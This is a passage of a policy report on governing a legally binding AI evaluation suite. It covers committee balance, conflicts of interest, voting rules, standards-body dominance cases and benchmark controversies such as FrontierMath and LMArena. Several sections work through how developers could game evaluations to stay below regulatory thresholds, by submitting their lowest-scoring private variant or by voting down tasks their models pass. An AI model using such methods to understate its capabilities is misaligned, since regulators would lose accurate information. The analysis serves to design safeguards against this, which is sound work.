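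A body of 21 might then have four developers, three deployers, four evaluators, five domain scientists, three members for the affected public and two from government agencies that don't set the threshold. Even if developers and deployers always voted together, their seven votes would put them in the same position as the seven developers in the earlier ballot. But a limit on each category does little if members of two categories usually want the same thing and the limits are too high. Five developers and three deployers, for example, would have eight votes and could block any task under the two-thirds rule.

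### A scientist with a developer's money

Suppose one of the five scientists is a university virologist whose laboratory gets a large grant from a developer. Under ANSI rules, a standards body normally classes people by the interests of their employer or of the sponsor they represent. A sponsor is an organisation that pays specifically for someone's part in the standards work. The developer pays for her research, not her committee work, so it isn't her sponsor. She must still disclose the grant, and the standards body then decides whether it changes her category. ANSI doesn't set an amount above which it does.

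That decision can determine whether a task is blocked. On the body with seven developers, the developers need only one other member to vote with them to block a task, even though the register lists exactly one-third of the members as developers.

The strictest solution is to count anyone who has taken a developer's money as a developer. This is simple to apply but might exclude much of the expertise the body needs, because developers fund a good deal of academic work on AI and give many researchers free use of their models. Disclosure alone is too weak, because readers can take a disclosed interest into account, but a committee has to decide which category the person belongs in. Baron and colleagues, for instance, disclose that the research centre where Baron works has received money from Qualcomm, a chip company with a large stake in how standards bodies treat patents.

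A workable rule might classify people by how much they would lose if they displeased a developer. Someone who holds shares in a developer, draws a salary from it or relies on it for most of a laboratory's budget would count as a developer. Someone with a small grant or free access to a model would still count as a scientist, but would disclose the support and not vote on tasks that the developer proposed. But each of these missing votes is an abstention, and with seven developers on the body, one abstention is enough to give the developers a veto. The body should therefore appoint substitutes who can vote in place of members with a conflict of interest.

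### Individuals or delegates

Members can sit as individuals, who vote on their own judgement, or as delegates, who vote as their organisation instructs. ISO and IEC use both. Countries appoint the experts in a working group, but the experts act in a personal capacity. National bodies later vote on the draft, and they are responsible for taking account of all the relevant interests in their country.

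A member who sits as an individual can change her mind during a meeting. Rough consensus depends on this, since answering an objection achieves little if the objector has instructions to maintain it. A delegate's vote is better evidence of what the organisation will accept afterwards, and outsiders can hold the organisation responsible for it. Sitting as an individual doesn't make someone independent, because the employer still pays the salary and travel. ANSI's practice of classing people by employer is therefore a sensible precaution even where members speak only for themselves.

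The ISO/IEC division of labour seems about right for an AI suite. Individual experts should judge whether a task works and measures what it is meant to measure. Delegates are better placed to decide the mix of topics and their weights, because that decision burdens some of the groups they represent more than others. The public would need representatives from organisations such as consumer groups or trade unions, since one citizen can't speak for the rest.

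### How long agreement takes

The best measurements come from the IETF, because it keeps public records of its work. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) studied RFCs, the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards and other results. The average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. The documents also became more complex and went through more drafts, so the method of reaching agreement explains only part of the increase.

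Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* found that the average document in the sample took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group. The final check for consensus across the IETF, together with review by its steering group, took only three to four months. A quicker final vote would therefore have saved little, because most of the time went on writing, testing and arguing beforehand.

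Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked how much of the delay came from commercial conflict. He started with a model of a committee whose members each back a different design. In each round the designs may improve, and the member with the best one offers it to the others, perhaps with a concession such as cheap patent licences. The committee can adopt a standard only if everyone accepts. Some delay is useful because a better design may turn up. Delay becomes excessive when winning brings private benefits, so that losers keep hoping for their own design, and concessions are also inefficient, meaning that the losers gain less from them than the winner gives up. Fully compensating the losers would then take too much from the winner, so they hold out for longer than is good for the group.

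To test this, Simcoe used IETF records from 1993 to 2003. To cancel out ordinary delays, he compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but doesn't endorse as standards, which go through the same publication process with much less at stake. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participants in a committee was associated with 7.8 more days to produce a standard. The private-sector share grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, which Simcoe interprets as a sign that such authors are less able or less willing to make concessions.

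These figures don't transfer directly to AI suites, where delays could well be worse. Companies that want their products to work together all lose something while they have no standard, but a developer whose model would come under special rules after a suite's next release gains from every month the committee spends arguing.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests about once a quarter, or every 13 weeks. The default consultation and voting periods for an ISO/IEC standard add up to 38 weeks: 12 to approve the project, eight for comments on a first draft, 12 for the main vote and six for the final one. Even if the committee shortens the approval vote to eight weeks, skips the first draft and avoids the final vote by making no technical changes after the main one, the total is still 20 weeks. NIST's ballots last 30 days, with one possible extension of 15, and members get another 30 days to reconsider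 if there are unresolved objections. That is 75 days at most, so formal voting can fit into a quarter if the tasks are ready when it starts.

### One task at a time or a whole release

A suite's owner normally publishes tasks in numbered releases, so the body can vote on each task or on the whole release.

Voting on each task separately keeps a dispute over one task from holding up the others. It also makes deals harder to hide, because a task that most members consider poor has to win its own vote. But if a release has 200 tasks and each takes half an hour to review, each member needs 100 hours. A developer can assign staff to do the reading, while a virologist with a teaching job can't, so the best-informed voters may be those with the most at stake.

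Separate votes can also produce a suite that nobody chose. The model in the earlier example, which solves 75% of website attacks and 35% of attacks on industrial equipment, would score 61% on a draft release with 13 website tasks and seven equipment tasks, just over a 60% threshold. If a group of members votes down two of the website tasks, the score falls to 59.4% and the rules no longer apply. A developer close to a threshold has a reason to oppose tasks that its model passes, and it can always say that they are too easy.

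Voting on the whole release lets every member consider the mix of tasks, but it encourages trading. Suppose 12 of the 21 members want task P, 12 want task Q, and five of these want both. Neither task would get the 14 votes it needs on its own. But 19 members want at least one of them, and if they would all rather have both tasks than neither, a release containing the pair passes by 19 votes to two. Resnick calls this horse-trading and considers it worse than giving in, because the group ends up with two unanswered objections instead of one. In Simcoe's model, however, making concessions easier shortens the delay. A committee that votes on whole releases may therefore agree sooner on a worse set of tasks.

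A body that votes on a whole release at once may also fail to agree on a good set of tasks. If 14 members approve of task P and 14 approve of task Q, but only seven approve of both, each task would pass separately. A release with both would get only seven votes if members rejected any release containing a task they thought faulty. A single vote on everything also gives a blocking minority more power. Seven developers and one ally could hold back 200 tasks because they disliked three, and the old release would stay in force in the meantime, including any tasks that had leaked or become too easy.

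The ISO/IEC procedure for uncontroversial questions could serve as a compromise. The committee's secretary circulates the question for four weeks, and it passes if no participating member objects. A single objection sends it to a vote. The body deciding an AI suite's tasks could handle most of them this way and vote separately on the contested ones. The delegates would then vote once on the whole release, to settle the mix of tasks and their weights. To stop one developer from contesting all 200 tasks, the body could require each objection to have a written technical reason and support from a member of another category. The four-week circulation and two 30-day ballots would take 88 days, just under a quarter, provided that no ballot needs an extension or a second round.

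## How companies come to dominate and what restrains them

A deciding body can respect every limit on seats and still do what one company wants. ANSI therefore treats dominance separately from balance, which is a count of members. Dominance is the use of superior strength, leverage or numbers to deny other views a fair hearing.

A body can be unbalanced without being dominated, or the reverse. If 12 of its 21 members are network security specialists, it is unbalanced, but nobody dominates it as long as the specialists consider what the other nine say. If seven of the 21 are developers, the body meets the one-third limit, but the developers may still dominate it if they write every task and send out hundreds of pages the night before the vote.

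### Who has to complain

Under ANSI's rules, a standards body must test for dominance only if someone with a direct and material interest claims in writing that it occurred. In the 1970s, ANSI had a rigid process for verifying that committees were balanced, but Baron and colleagues found that by 1987 it called for that check only after a complaint about dominance.

A 2026 case shows how the rule works. Andrew Sulner, who examines disputed documents, objected to a new training standard for his profession. The older guidelines let trainees complete their hours full-time in two years or part-time in up to four. The new standard removed the part-time option, and Sulner believed this was because examiners who had trained full-time dominated the committee. He and six others complained in writing in January 2024. The standards body, the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, rejected his appeals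 but couldn't show that it had investigated the claim. After a hearing in August 2026, ANSI (2026) withdrew its approval of the standard for that reason alone. It did not decide whether anyone had dominated the committee, and it had no power to restore the part-time option.

The safeguard worked, but the hearing came 30 months after the complaint. A suite with quarterly updates would have gone through ten releases in that time. Sulner also had advantages that few people have, including a law degree and close knowledge of the committee. A patients' group or a trade union might never learn that a working group had discarded a task it cared about, let alone have someone to write the complaint. Rival companies have the staff to notice, so a rule that depends on complaints mostly protects them.

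The *Standards Board Bylaws* of IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, require its committees to monitor working groups for signs of dominance and report any suspicion to the standards board. They also define dominance more broadly than ANSI does, including the use of leverage to hinder progress. The definition could therefore cover a group of developers who block everyone else's tasks without pushing through any of their own. IEEE's approach seems the better model for an AI suite, provided that the deciding body has staff to do the monitoring.

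### Packing a meeting

The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members had to decide whether the code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. An expert panel had approved the change, but it still needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

Almost all conduit was then made of steel. Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and attendance. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390.

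The association's board turned down an appeal because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. The plastic conduit's manufacturer then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied claimed the legal immunity that protects lobbying, since it knew governments would adopt the code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this claim by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the association was a private body with no official authority from any government, and that some of its decision-makers had a financial interest in restraining competition. Following the association's rules was no defence if those rules failed to prevent such bias.

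The judgment may give less protection to a suite that a government agency runs, because companies that lobby the agency about its tasks would have a stronger claim to immunity. Such a suite would need its own rules against packing. A company with influence over appointments could pack a fixed body of 21 members over several years, even though nobody could do so on the day of a vote.

### Speaking for the committee

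A company may not need votes if one of its employees holds the right post in a standards body. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety codes for boilers, and governments have made many of them law. In the early 1970s the market leader in one boiler safety device, McDonnell & Miller, lost a large customer to a smaller rival called Hydrolevel. One of McDonnell & Miller's vice presidents was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that dealt with such devices, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982).

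According to Baron and colleagues, the vice chairman and the chairman, who also worked for a company affiliated with McDonnell & Miller, then issued a letter on ASME letterhead. It stated that devices of Hydrolevel's type gave no positive assurance of meeting the safety standard. McDonnell & Miller's staff passed the letter to customers, and Hydrolevel lost a lot of business. When Hydrolevel sued, McDonnell & Miller settled, but ASME argued that it wasn't responsible for what its volunteers did. The court held ASME liable for triple damages because only ASME could take systematic steps to stop its officials from misusing its name.

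An AI suite would raise many questions like the one in that letter, such as whether a model passes if it guesses a password instead of breaking into the server to get it. Somebody has to answer these questions between meetings, and an answer can change a score as much as a vote on the task would. The chair of a small technical group could therefore help their employer without anyone else on the deciding body knowing there had been a choice.

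### Votes with a hidden sponsor

The IEEE's 802.20 working group was writing a mobile broadband standard that would compete with WiMAX, which Intel and Motorola favoured. Its members voted as individuals. By 2006 the chip company Qualcomm held an estimated two-thirds to three-quarters of the votes, according to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*. Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE* reported complaints from Intel and Motorola members that consultants were voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. The group's chairman had called himself an independent consultant but acknowledged that Qualcomm was a client.

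In June 2006 IEEE suspended the 802.20 group for almost four months. Mills (2006), writing for the standards board in *Status of 802.20*, explained that the group had become unusually contentious, with three appeals pending, and that a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance.

IEEE then tried to remedy the problem by appointing new officers and tightening its disclosure rules. The IEEE 802 Executive Committee told members to name everyone who paid for their participation, directly or indirectly, and the ultimate parent company of each sponsor. Members whose contracts required secrecy had to obtain a waiver or lose their vote. If a member made a false statement, other people with the same affiliation could also lose their right to participate.

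Members of the supervising executive committee had conflicts of interest too. When the committee discussed them by telephone that October, only two of those present had no apparent conflict. Those two reviewed the details, cleared nine colleagues and excluded seven from decisions about 802.20, according to the IEEE 802 Executive Committee's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*.

These measures were not enough, since disclosure had shown whom the members represented but had not changed how many votes they had. Microwave Journal's *IEEE modifies balloting procedures in IEEE 802.20* quotes the committee's chair as saying that concerns about dominance had continued after the reorganisation. In July 2007, more than a year after the suspension, the supervisors gave each company or other organisation a single vote. The working group then voted, with none against, to send its draft to a ballot.

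### Recruiting countries

If countries vote, a company can look for supporters inside each one. Microsoft's Office Open XML file format, ISO/IEC 29500, failed its first ballot. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reported that 53% of participating members' votes were in favour and 26% of all votes were against.

The best-documented recruiting took place in Sweden, where more than 20 companies, many with strong links to Microsoft, joined the standards body in the days before it decided how to vote. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) put the cost of joining for a small company at 17,000 kronor, then a little over $2,000. A Microsoft employee had written to two business partners, asking them to join and mentioning marketing help. Microsoft maintained in *Open XML* that the employee withdrew the message within hours and that the company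 itself reported the matter to the standards body.

The Swedish body's rules allowed members to join late, and its spokeswoman pointed out that both sides had brought in late joiners. It annulled its vote in favour anyway, officially because one member had voted twice, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*, and Sweden abstained. Edge (2007), in *OOXML loses a battle*, also noted that eleven countries had changed their voting class at the last minute, which matters because only participating members count towards the two-thirds majority.

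Participating members voted 24 to eight in favour in the second count, which succeeded (Mara, 2008, *Office Open XML Officially Approved As International Standard*). It would have failed if three supporters had voted against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

It isn't clear that recruiting decided the outcome. The Swedish campaign ended in an abstention, and the months of discussion between the two ballots could explain many of the changed votes. But the case reveals a weakness in voting by delegates, since a limit on seats at the international level doesn't restrict who joins the national bodies that instruct them. An AI suite with a seat for "deployers" or "the public" would have the same weakness if a developer could pay its customers to join the organisation that fills the seat.

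### Routes in AI evaluation

Developers can influence AI evaluations without going through a committee, for example by paying for the tasks. After OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, conceded that the institute should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about the arrangement. Epoch also said it would withhold the solutions to about 50 problems to check whether a model did worse on those.

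A check of that size can catch only a large effect. Suppose a model solves about a quarter of 300 problems, 50 of which were held back. The standard error of the difference between its scores on the held-back problems and the other 250 is nearly seven percentage points, so the gap would have to be about 13 points to stand out clearly from chance. A developer that had gained five points from seeing solutions would probably escape notice. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, but when a buyer owns the answers, it is hard for anyone to prove that the buyer behaved properly.

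Another route to dominance is to test many versions of a model privately and publish only one result. LMArena runs a popular leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In its experiments, training on such data raised a model's performance on similar questions by as much as 112% in relative terms.

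LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors and misleading statements. It argued that a developer that submits more models than another isn't treating the other unfairly. It has a point that private tests can help developers find out what users like, but letting the developer choose which result to publish is a problem. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as admitting that the Llama 4 team fudged its results slightly by using different models for different benchmarks.

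A developer would pick its highest score for a leaderboard, but it might prefer its lowest near a legal threshold. Suppose it has 27 variants of a model, each of which would solve 62% of a large pool of tasks, and an evaluator tests each variant on a fresh sample of 400. The standard error of each score is 2.4 percentage points, and the lowest of the 27 scores will typically be about two standard errors too low, or 57%. If the developer may submit that score alone, it can stay below a 60% threshold with a model that would solve 62% of the full pool.

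Companies can also send more people than anyone else. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members, 55% from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. This doesn't establish dominance in ANSI's sense, because national delegations cast the formal votes and consultants may have many kinds of client. But much of the influence in standards work comes from writing drafts, and the people available to write them were mostly from business.

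Developers may be able to keep a flawed suite in use even without a majority. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that AI companies have little incentive to drop benchmarks on which their models look good. On a committee where a third of the votes can block a change, companies with that share could refuse to approve a replacement.

### Industry's case

Developers have good reasons to want a large role. They employ many of the people who know how to test advanced models, and they own the models and much of the computing power needed to test them. They also see failures that outsiders can't, such as a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong. Influence that comes from being right about such things isn't dominance under ANSI's definition, as long as other people get a fair hearing.

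An interested party can be right as well as self-serving. The jury in the conduit case found that Allied acted partly because it sincerely believed plastic was unsafe, and there was some scientific basis for worrying about toxic fumes in fires. Qualcomm's contributions revived a working group that had made little progress for more than two years. Its rivals Intel and Motorola, which brought the complaints, stood to gain from delay.

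History also offers some support for small groups with similar aims. In the 1980s many computer companies found the formal standards bodies too slow and set up their own consortia. Baron and colleagues recount how OSI, an inclusive international project to connect computers, suffered from conflicts among its many participants and lost to the internet, which a smaller and more uniform group had designed. However, the internet's early designers came mainly from universities and government, and the historian Andrew Russell credits its success partly to insulation from commercial and political pressure. The example therefore seems to support a small independent technical team more than a committee of competing developers.

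The most practical argument for giving developers influence is that they can refuse to cooperate. The US testing centre's agreements with developers are voluntary, and so is participation in the classified cyber tests under the executive order. A suite that the main developers reject may never be run on their newest models before release. A law could require them to take part, but officials would still need their help to set up a model properly, and a developer could comply slowly. Designers of a suite therefore have to leave developers enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile. Giving them control over the final decision would be a mistake, however, because developers who control a suite can keep a regulator from learning much that they don't want it to know.

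### What each remedy would catch

Requiring people to disclose their funding helps expose hidden sponsors. It would have revealed the 802.20 consultants' ties earlier and let the FrontierMath mathematicians decide whether to work for OpenAI. It does not stop anyone from dominating openly, since Allied's recruits could have declared their ties to the company and still voted. Disclosure rules also have gaps. The IEEE rule covers employers and anyone who supports a person's participation in standards work, so it would not cover a developer's grant to a virologist's laboratory unless the grant also paid for her committee work.

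Counting a company's people as one vote is a much stronger restraint. IEEE now uses this as its default remedy for dominance. In the conduit case, it would have reduced Allied's 155 votes to one, and plastic would have won by 390 to 240, assuming all 155 people attended. But the rule depends on how the body defines a company. IEEE treats an organisation as controlled when another owns more than half of it. Large technology companies have held minority stakes in AI developers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Under IEEE's definition, the investor and the developer could keep separate votes despite their shared interests. An AI suite could use a lower ownership limit, perhaps 20%, and also treat major cloud or supply contracts as a reason to combine votes. The rule still wouldn't stop several independent developers from voting together.

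A waiting period before new members can vote would have stopped the steel companies' recruits and the late joiners in Sweden, but not Qualcomm, which could afford to send people to meeting after meeting. Attendance rules of this kind may even help large companies, since a small charity will find it harder to attend four meetings before its vote counts.

Recusal, in which people with a conflict of interest take no part in a decision, would have kept the boiler company's vice president away from questions about his competitor's product. It works best for narrow decisions like this. When most of the field shares a conflict, recusal can leave very few people to decide. The two members who cleared some colleagues and excluded others in 2006 had to judge almost the whole executive committee. Recusal also doesn't stop people from giving advice before they formally leave the room, so a conflicted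 expert should put any technical evidence in writing where everyone can see it.

Pooled funding prevents one developer from owning the tasks it has paid for. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the suite's owner would use the money to commission tasks and would keep the rights to them. If contributions are voluntary, a large contributor can still threaten to leave. With five equal contributors, one departure would cost a fifth of the budget. A compulsory levy, set by law and based on something like revenue from AI models, removes that threat. The industry as a whole would keep some influence over the suite's owner, because developers can lobby the legislature for a lower levy. Some public money would help, particularly for tasks that every developer would rather leave out.

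Paying public-interest members for their travel and time reduces the advantage of participants who can afford to attend, but it isn't enough if those members must then review 200 technical tasks alone. They also need an adviser, chosen by someone other than the developers, who can run a task and explain why it might be faulty. Three well-prepared members can still lose every vote, but this support helps them notice dominance and write the complaint that ANSI's rules require.

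Outside audit can find problems that no member has reported. An auditor could check who wrote and paid for each task, which tasks a working group discarded and why, and how many times each developer tested a model before its official result. The evaluator could deal with most private testing by registering every run in advance and taking the official score from a run that the developer can't withdraw. This would still miss rehearsals on a developer's own copies of similar tasks. An audit also depends on the quality of the records, and it may not correct a bad decision. ANSI could reverse the approval of the forensic training standard because a record was missing, but it had no authority to judge the training rules themselves.

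No single remedy covers every case, but merged votes and compulsory funding are worth more than disclosure because they change who has power, while disclosure mainly shows who has it. An evaluation suite that determines legal duties should have merged votes and compulsory funding from the start, instead of waiting, as IEEE did, until disclosure and new officers have failed.

### When competitors agree on tests

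Developers who sit together on a deciding body are competitors, and US antitrust law forbids competitors to conspire to restrain trade. Agreeing on a sound test is normally legitimate, but it becomes a danger if, for example, three large developers favour tasks that only their own expensive testing equipment can run, so that smaller companies can't get a score. Developers might also use a meeting about tasks to coordinate prices or release dates.

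The U.S. Supreme Court observed in the conduit case that the law permits competitors to set private standards together on the understanding that the process will be nonpartisan and benefit competition. Limits on dominance therefore protect the suite legally as well as serving fairness. After the ASME judgment, standards bodies had reason to fear paying triple damages for their participants' behaviour. According to Baron and colleagues, Congress eased that risk in 2004 by extending to standards bodies some protections it had earlier given to joint research ventures. To qualify, a body needs procedures that include a balance of interests, which was the issue in the dispute over antivirus testing.

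Antitrust concerns already extend to AI safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

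The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so it has little bearing on whether a shared suite would be lawful. It could still make company lawyers more cautious about joint meetings.

For a suite, guidance from regulators seems better than an exemption from antitrust law. A broad exemption would remove one of the few penalties for packing a committee, and the work doesn't require competitors to share much that is commercially sensitive. They need to discuss whether a task works, what it measures and how to score it, but not their release dates or prices. The deciding body could keep minutes, have a lawyer attend, and have each developer send results for unreleased models separately to the evaluator, so that no developer learns from the suite how close its competitors are to a release.

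## How a task is admitted

If a suite's scores have legal consequences, its admission process has to catch faulty and slanted tasks before anyone's duties depend on them. The table sets out a full process for such a suite, combining practices from standards bodies and existing AI benchmarks.

| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for tasks | The suite's owner | Only people with spare time and programming skill respond | Most proposals come from a few organisations or cover one subject |
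| Written rationale | The proposer | The task tests something other than the ability it names | Experts who read only the task describe its purpose differently |
| Conflict-of-interest statement | The proposer, with a check by staff | A developer paid for the task or has practised on it | One developer's models do unusually well |
| Technical review | Subject experts and an engineer | The answer is wrong, or the scoring rule rejects good solutions | Reviewers who work through the task get a different answer |
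| Trial runs | An evaluator, with several models and skilled people | The software breaks, or a shortcut earns full marks | The author's own solution fails, or an empty one passes |
| Comment | The public, or a few cleared experts if the task is secret | Only companies have time to reply | Nearly all comments come from one interest category |
| Decision | The deciding body | Members vote according to whose model passes | Votes split by employer, with thin reasons |
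| Versioned release | The suite's owner | People compare scores from different versions | One model has two scores under the same suite name |

The call for tasks determines who responds. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing a benchmark takes four kinds of expertise that one person rarely has: knowledge of the subject, machine-learning engineering, statistics and running software. A doctor may know exactly what a dangerous mistake looks like but be unable to turn it into a working task. Unless the suite's owner pays engineers to help such people, most tasks will probably come from those who already build AI software.

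Reviewers are scarce too. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of research problems for AI agents, recruits them from among its contributors. A physicist whose own task has passed an initial check can review tasks in a neighbouring field, after a one-to-one meeting and an audit of the first review. In a suite with legal consequences, though, a developer's employees could be reviewing tasks that their competitors proposed, so reviewers would also have to declare their interests. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, has one expert look for faults in a task and a more senior one decide whether to accept it, reject it or send it back.

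Trial runs need controls as well as models. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether written guidance helps agents, requires the task author's solution to get full marks. This is a useful minimum, but it only proves that someone who knows the answer can satisfy the scoring rule. A skilled person who hasn't seen the solution should also try the task, using only the instructions a model would get.

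### SPEC CPU 2026

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit consortium, has been getting competitors to agree on tasks since it was founded in 1988. Its SPEC CPU suites measure how quickly a computer's processor, memory and compiler (the software that translates source code into processor instructions) run demanding programs. Server buyers use the results, so a program that suits one company's chips can be worth a lot of money to that company.

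SPEC released the latest suite in May 2026, nine years after the previous one. SPEC (2026) lists 11 companies on the committee: AMD, Ampere, Arm, Dell, HPE, IBM, IEIT, Intel, NVIDIA, Oracle and SiFive. The committee evaluated more than 70 applications and chose 38. Fourteen of these come in two versions, which makes 52 benchmarks in all. One version measures the time for a single job, and the other measures how much work the machine does when it runs many copies. *SPEC CPU2026* (2026) counts nine of the 38 that share a name with a program in the 2017 suite, but these use newer code or different inputs.

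The candidates came from the committee's own research and from a public search that ran from February 2020 to March 2023. SPEC's published rules barred entries from companies, from employees and contractors of SPEC's members, and from their immediate families. Entrants had to show that their programs qualified. SPEC paid up to $9,000 for a program: $1,500 if it ran in SPEC's test system and produced answers that SPEC could check, up to $2,500 for inputs of several sizes, up to $2,000 for fixing problems that appeared on other machines, and $3,000 on final acceptance. Because SPEC paid by stage, entrants earned something even if SPEC later rejected the program, so they had less reason to hide a fault.

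*SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an account by the people who built the suite, reports that the search drew 33 candidates from outsiders, of which 24 were admitted. The other 14 applications in the suite must have come from the 40 or so candidates that the committee found itself. Outsiders' candidates were therefore admitted about twice as often, perhaps because their authors were available to fix problems.

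The committee looked for programs that people really use, that spend at least 95% of their time computing, and that do the same amount of work on every machine. Madhav and colleagues also name some of the rejects, which is unusual and makes the criteria much easier to judge:

- Llama.cpp, a program for running language models, depends on code written for particular processors. The committee had to remove that code to be fair to the others. The remaining program spent 95% of its time in one inefficient loop, so it no longer resembled the software that people use.
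- HiGHS, which solves optimisation problems, could take a longer or shorter route to the answer depending on the machine. The committee could make the work equal only by giving it a trivial problem.
- Four data compression programs behaved so similarly that the committee kept only two.
- A small program modelled on financial software didn't represent modern methods, and SPEC also avoids code that members write specially for a suite, in case it looks biased.

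SPEC (2024) makes organisations earn their votes on its committees. The recommended minimum is 48 hours of work a month, and a member that misses two consecutive meetings loses its vote until it attends two more. A motion needs more than two-thirds of the yes and no votes, unless the committee has switched to a simple majority. If all 11 companies voted under the two-thirds rule, a motion would need eight votes, and any four companies could block it. The minutes should record why members voted no or abstained, so the others can respond. Once a suite is ready, the wider membership has four weeks to comment. The committee then votes on whether to recommend it, a steering committee votes on the release, and the board gives final approval.

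Testing probably does more than voting to keep the suite fair. The members make four competing families of processor, and the committee runs candidate programs on the members' products with both free and commercial compilers. Every system has to produce the same answer, within a set tolerance. If a program favours AMD's chips, Intel's engineers can find out and have a commercial reason to complain. The committee also closely examines any candidate that seems tuned for a member's processors, and often excludes it.

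The scoring limits what a company can gain from a trick that works on one program. Each program's score is a ratio of speeds, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. In a group of 14 programs, doubling the speed of one multiplies the overall score by 2^(1/14), an increase of about 5%.

Silber-Chaussumier (2026), in *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, writes that members know a fair suite benefits them more than a skewed one. She chairs the committee, so she is hardly neutral, but her claim makes commercial sense because buyers would ignore results they didn't trust.

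An AI suite can't rely on rivalry to the same extent. Chip makers compete for relative position, so a program on which every chip looks 10% faster helps none of them. AI developers whose models are close to a legal threshold all gain if every model scores lower. On a committee of only developers, nobody would have a commercial reason to object to a needlessly hard task. The SPEC committee would also break ANSI's one-third limit on any interest category, because all 11 companies on it are producers. An AI suite could usefully copy SPEC's practice of testing every candidate on every rival's system, but it would also need members who lose out when scores are too low, such as representatives of the affected public.

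A shared AI evaluation couldn't copy SPEC's six-year timetable. SPEC spent much of that time rewriting programs so that they would keep working on very different machines for decades, which AI tasks don't need to do.

### Working groups at MLCommons

MLCommons also relies on groups of its members. Its MLPerf suites measure how fast hardware trains or runs AI models. For each test, a working group chooses a model, a dataset and an accuracy level that every entrant must reach, so that nobody can gain speed by giving worse answers.

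For the AILuminate suite, a working group first agreed on 12 hazard categories and on what would count as an unsafe reply. Outside suppliers then wrote prompts to fit. The first full version, released in December 2024, had 24,000 prompts, half of them secret. The main advantage of this order is that somebody plans the mix of topics in advance. If a suite accepts good tasks from whoever sends them, the mix depends on who had the time and interest to contribute.

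### Open submission

BIG-bench, which Google researchers organised and published in 2022, is the best-known early example of open submission. Contributors posted tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, and reviewers commented in public. Reviewers preferred tasks that the models of the time could not fully solve. Those whose tasks were accepted became co-authors of the paper. The benchmark included 204 tasks from about 450 authors, on subjects from chess to social bias.

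The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam made this preference a rule. They sent a question to human reviewers only if a set of leading models had failed it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, explain that popular tests were saturated, with models scoring above 90%. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these produced questions that the models failed and that went to reviewers. The final public set has 2,500 questions.

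Contributors thus had a strong reason to write questions that models got wrong. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, so they had little time to find out why the models got it wrong. The organisers invited the public to report errors until 21 March 2025 and finalised the public set on 3 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

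Many errors remained. The estimate of about 30% for biology and chemistry came from the research organisation FutureHouse, which looked for published evidence that contradicted the answers. The organisers' own check of a health-related subset found 18%, or 25% with a stricter way of counting disagreement between experts. In September 2026, 17 months after the organisers had settled the set, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reported that the set's answers to 16 of 99 physics questions were wrong or physically impossible. The 99 weren't a random sample, because the researchers chose text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

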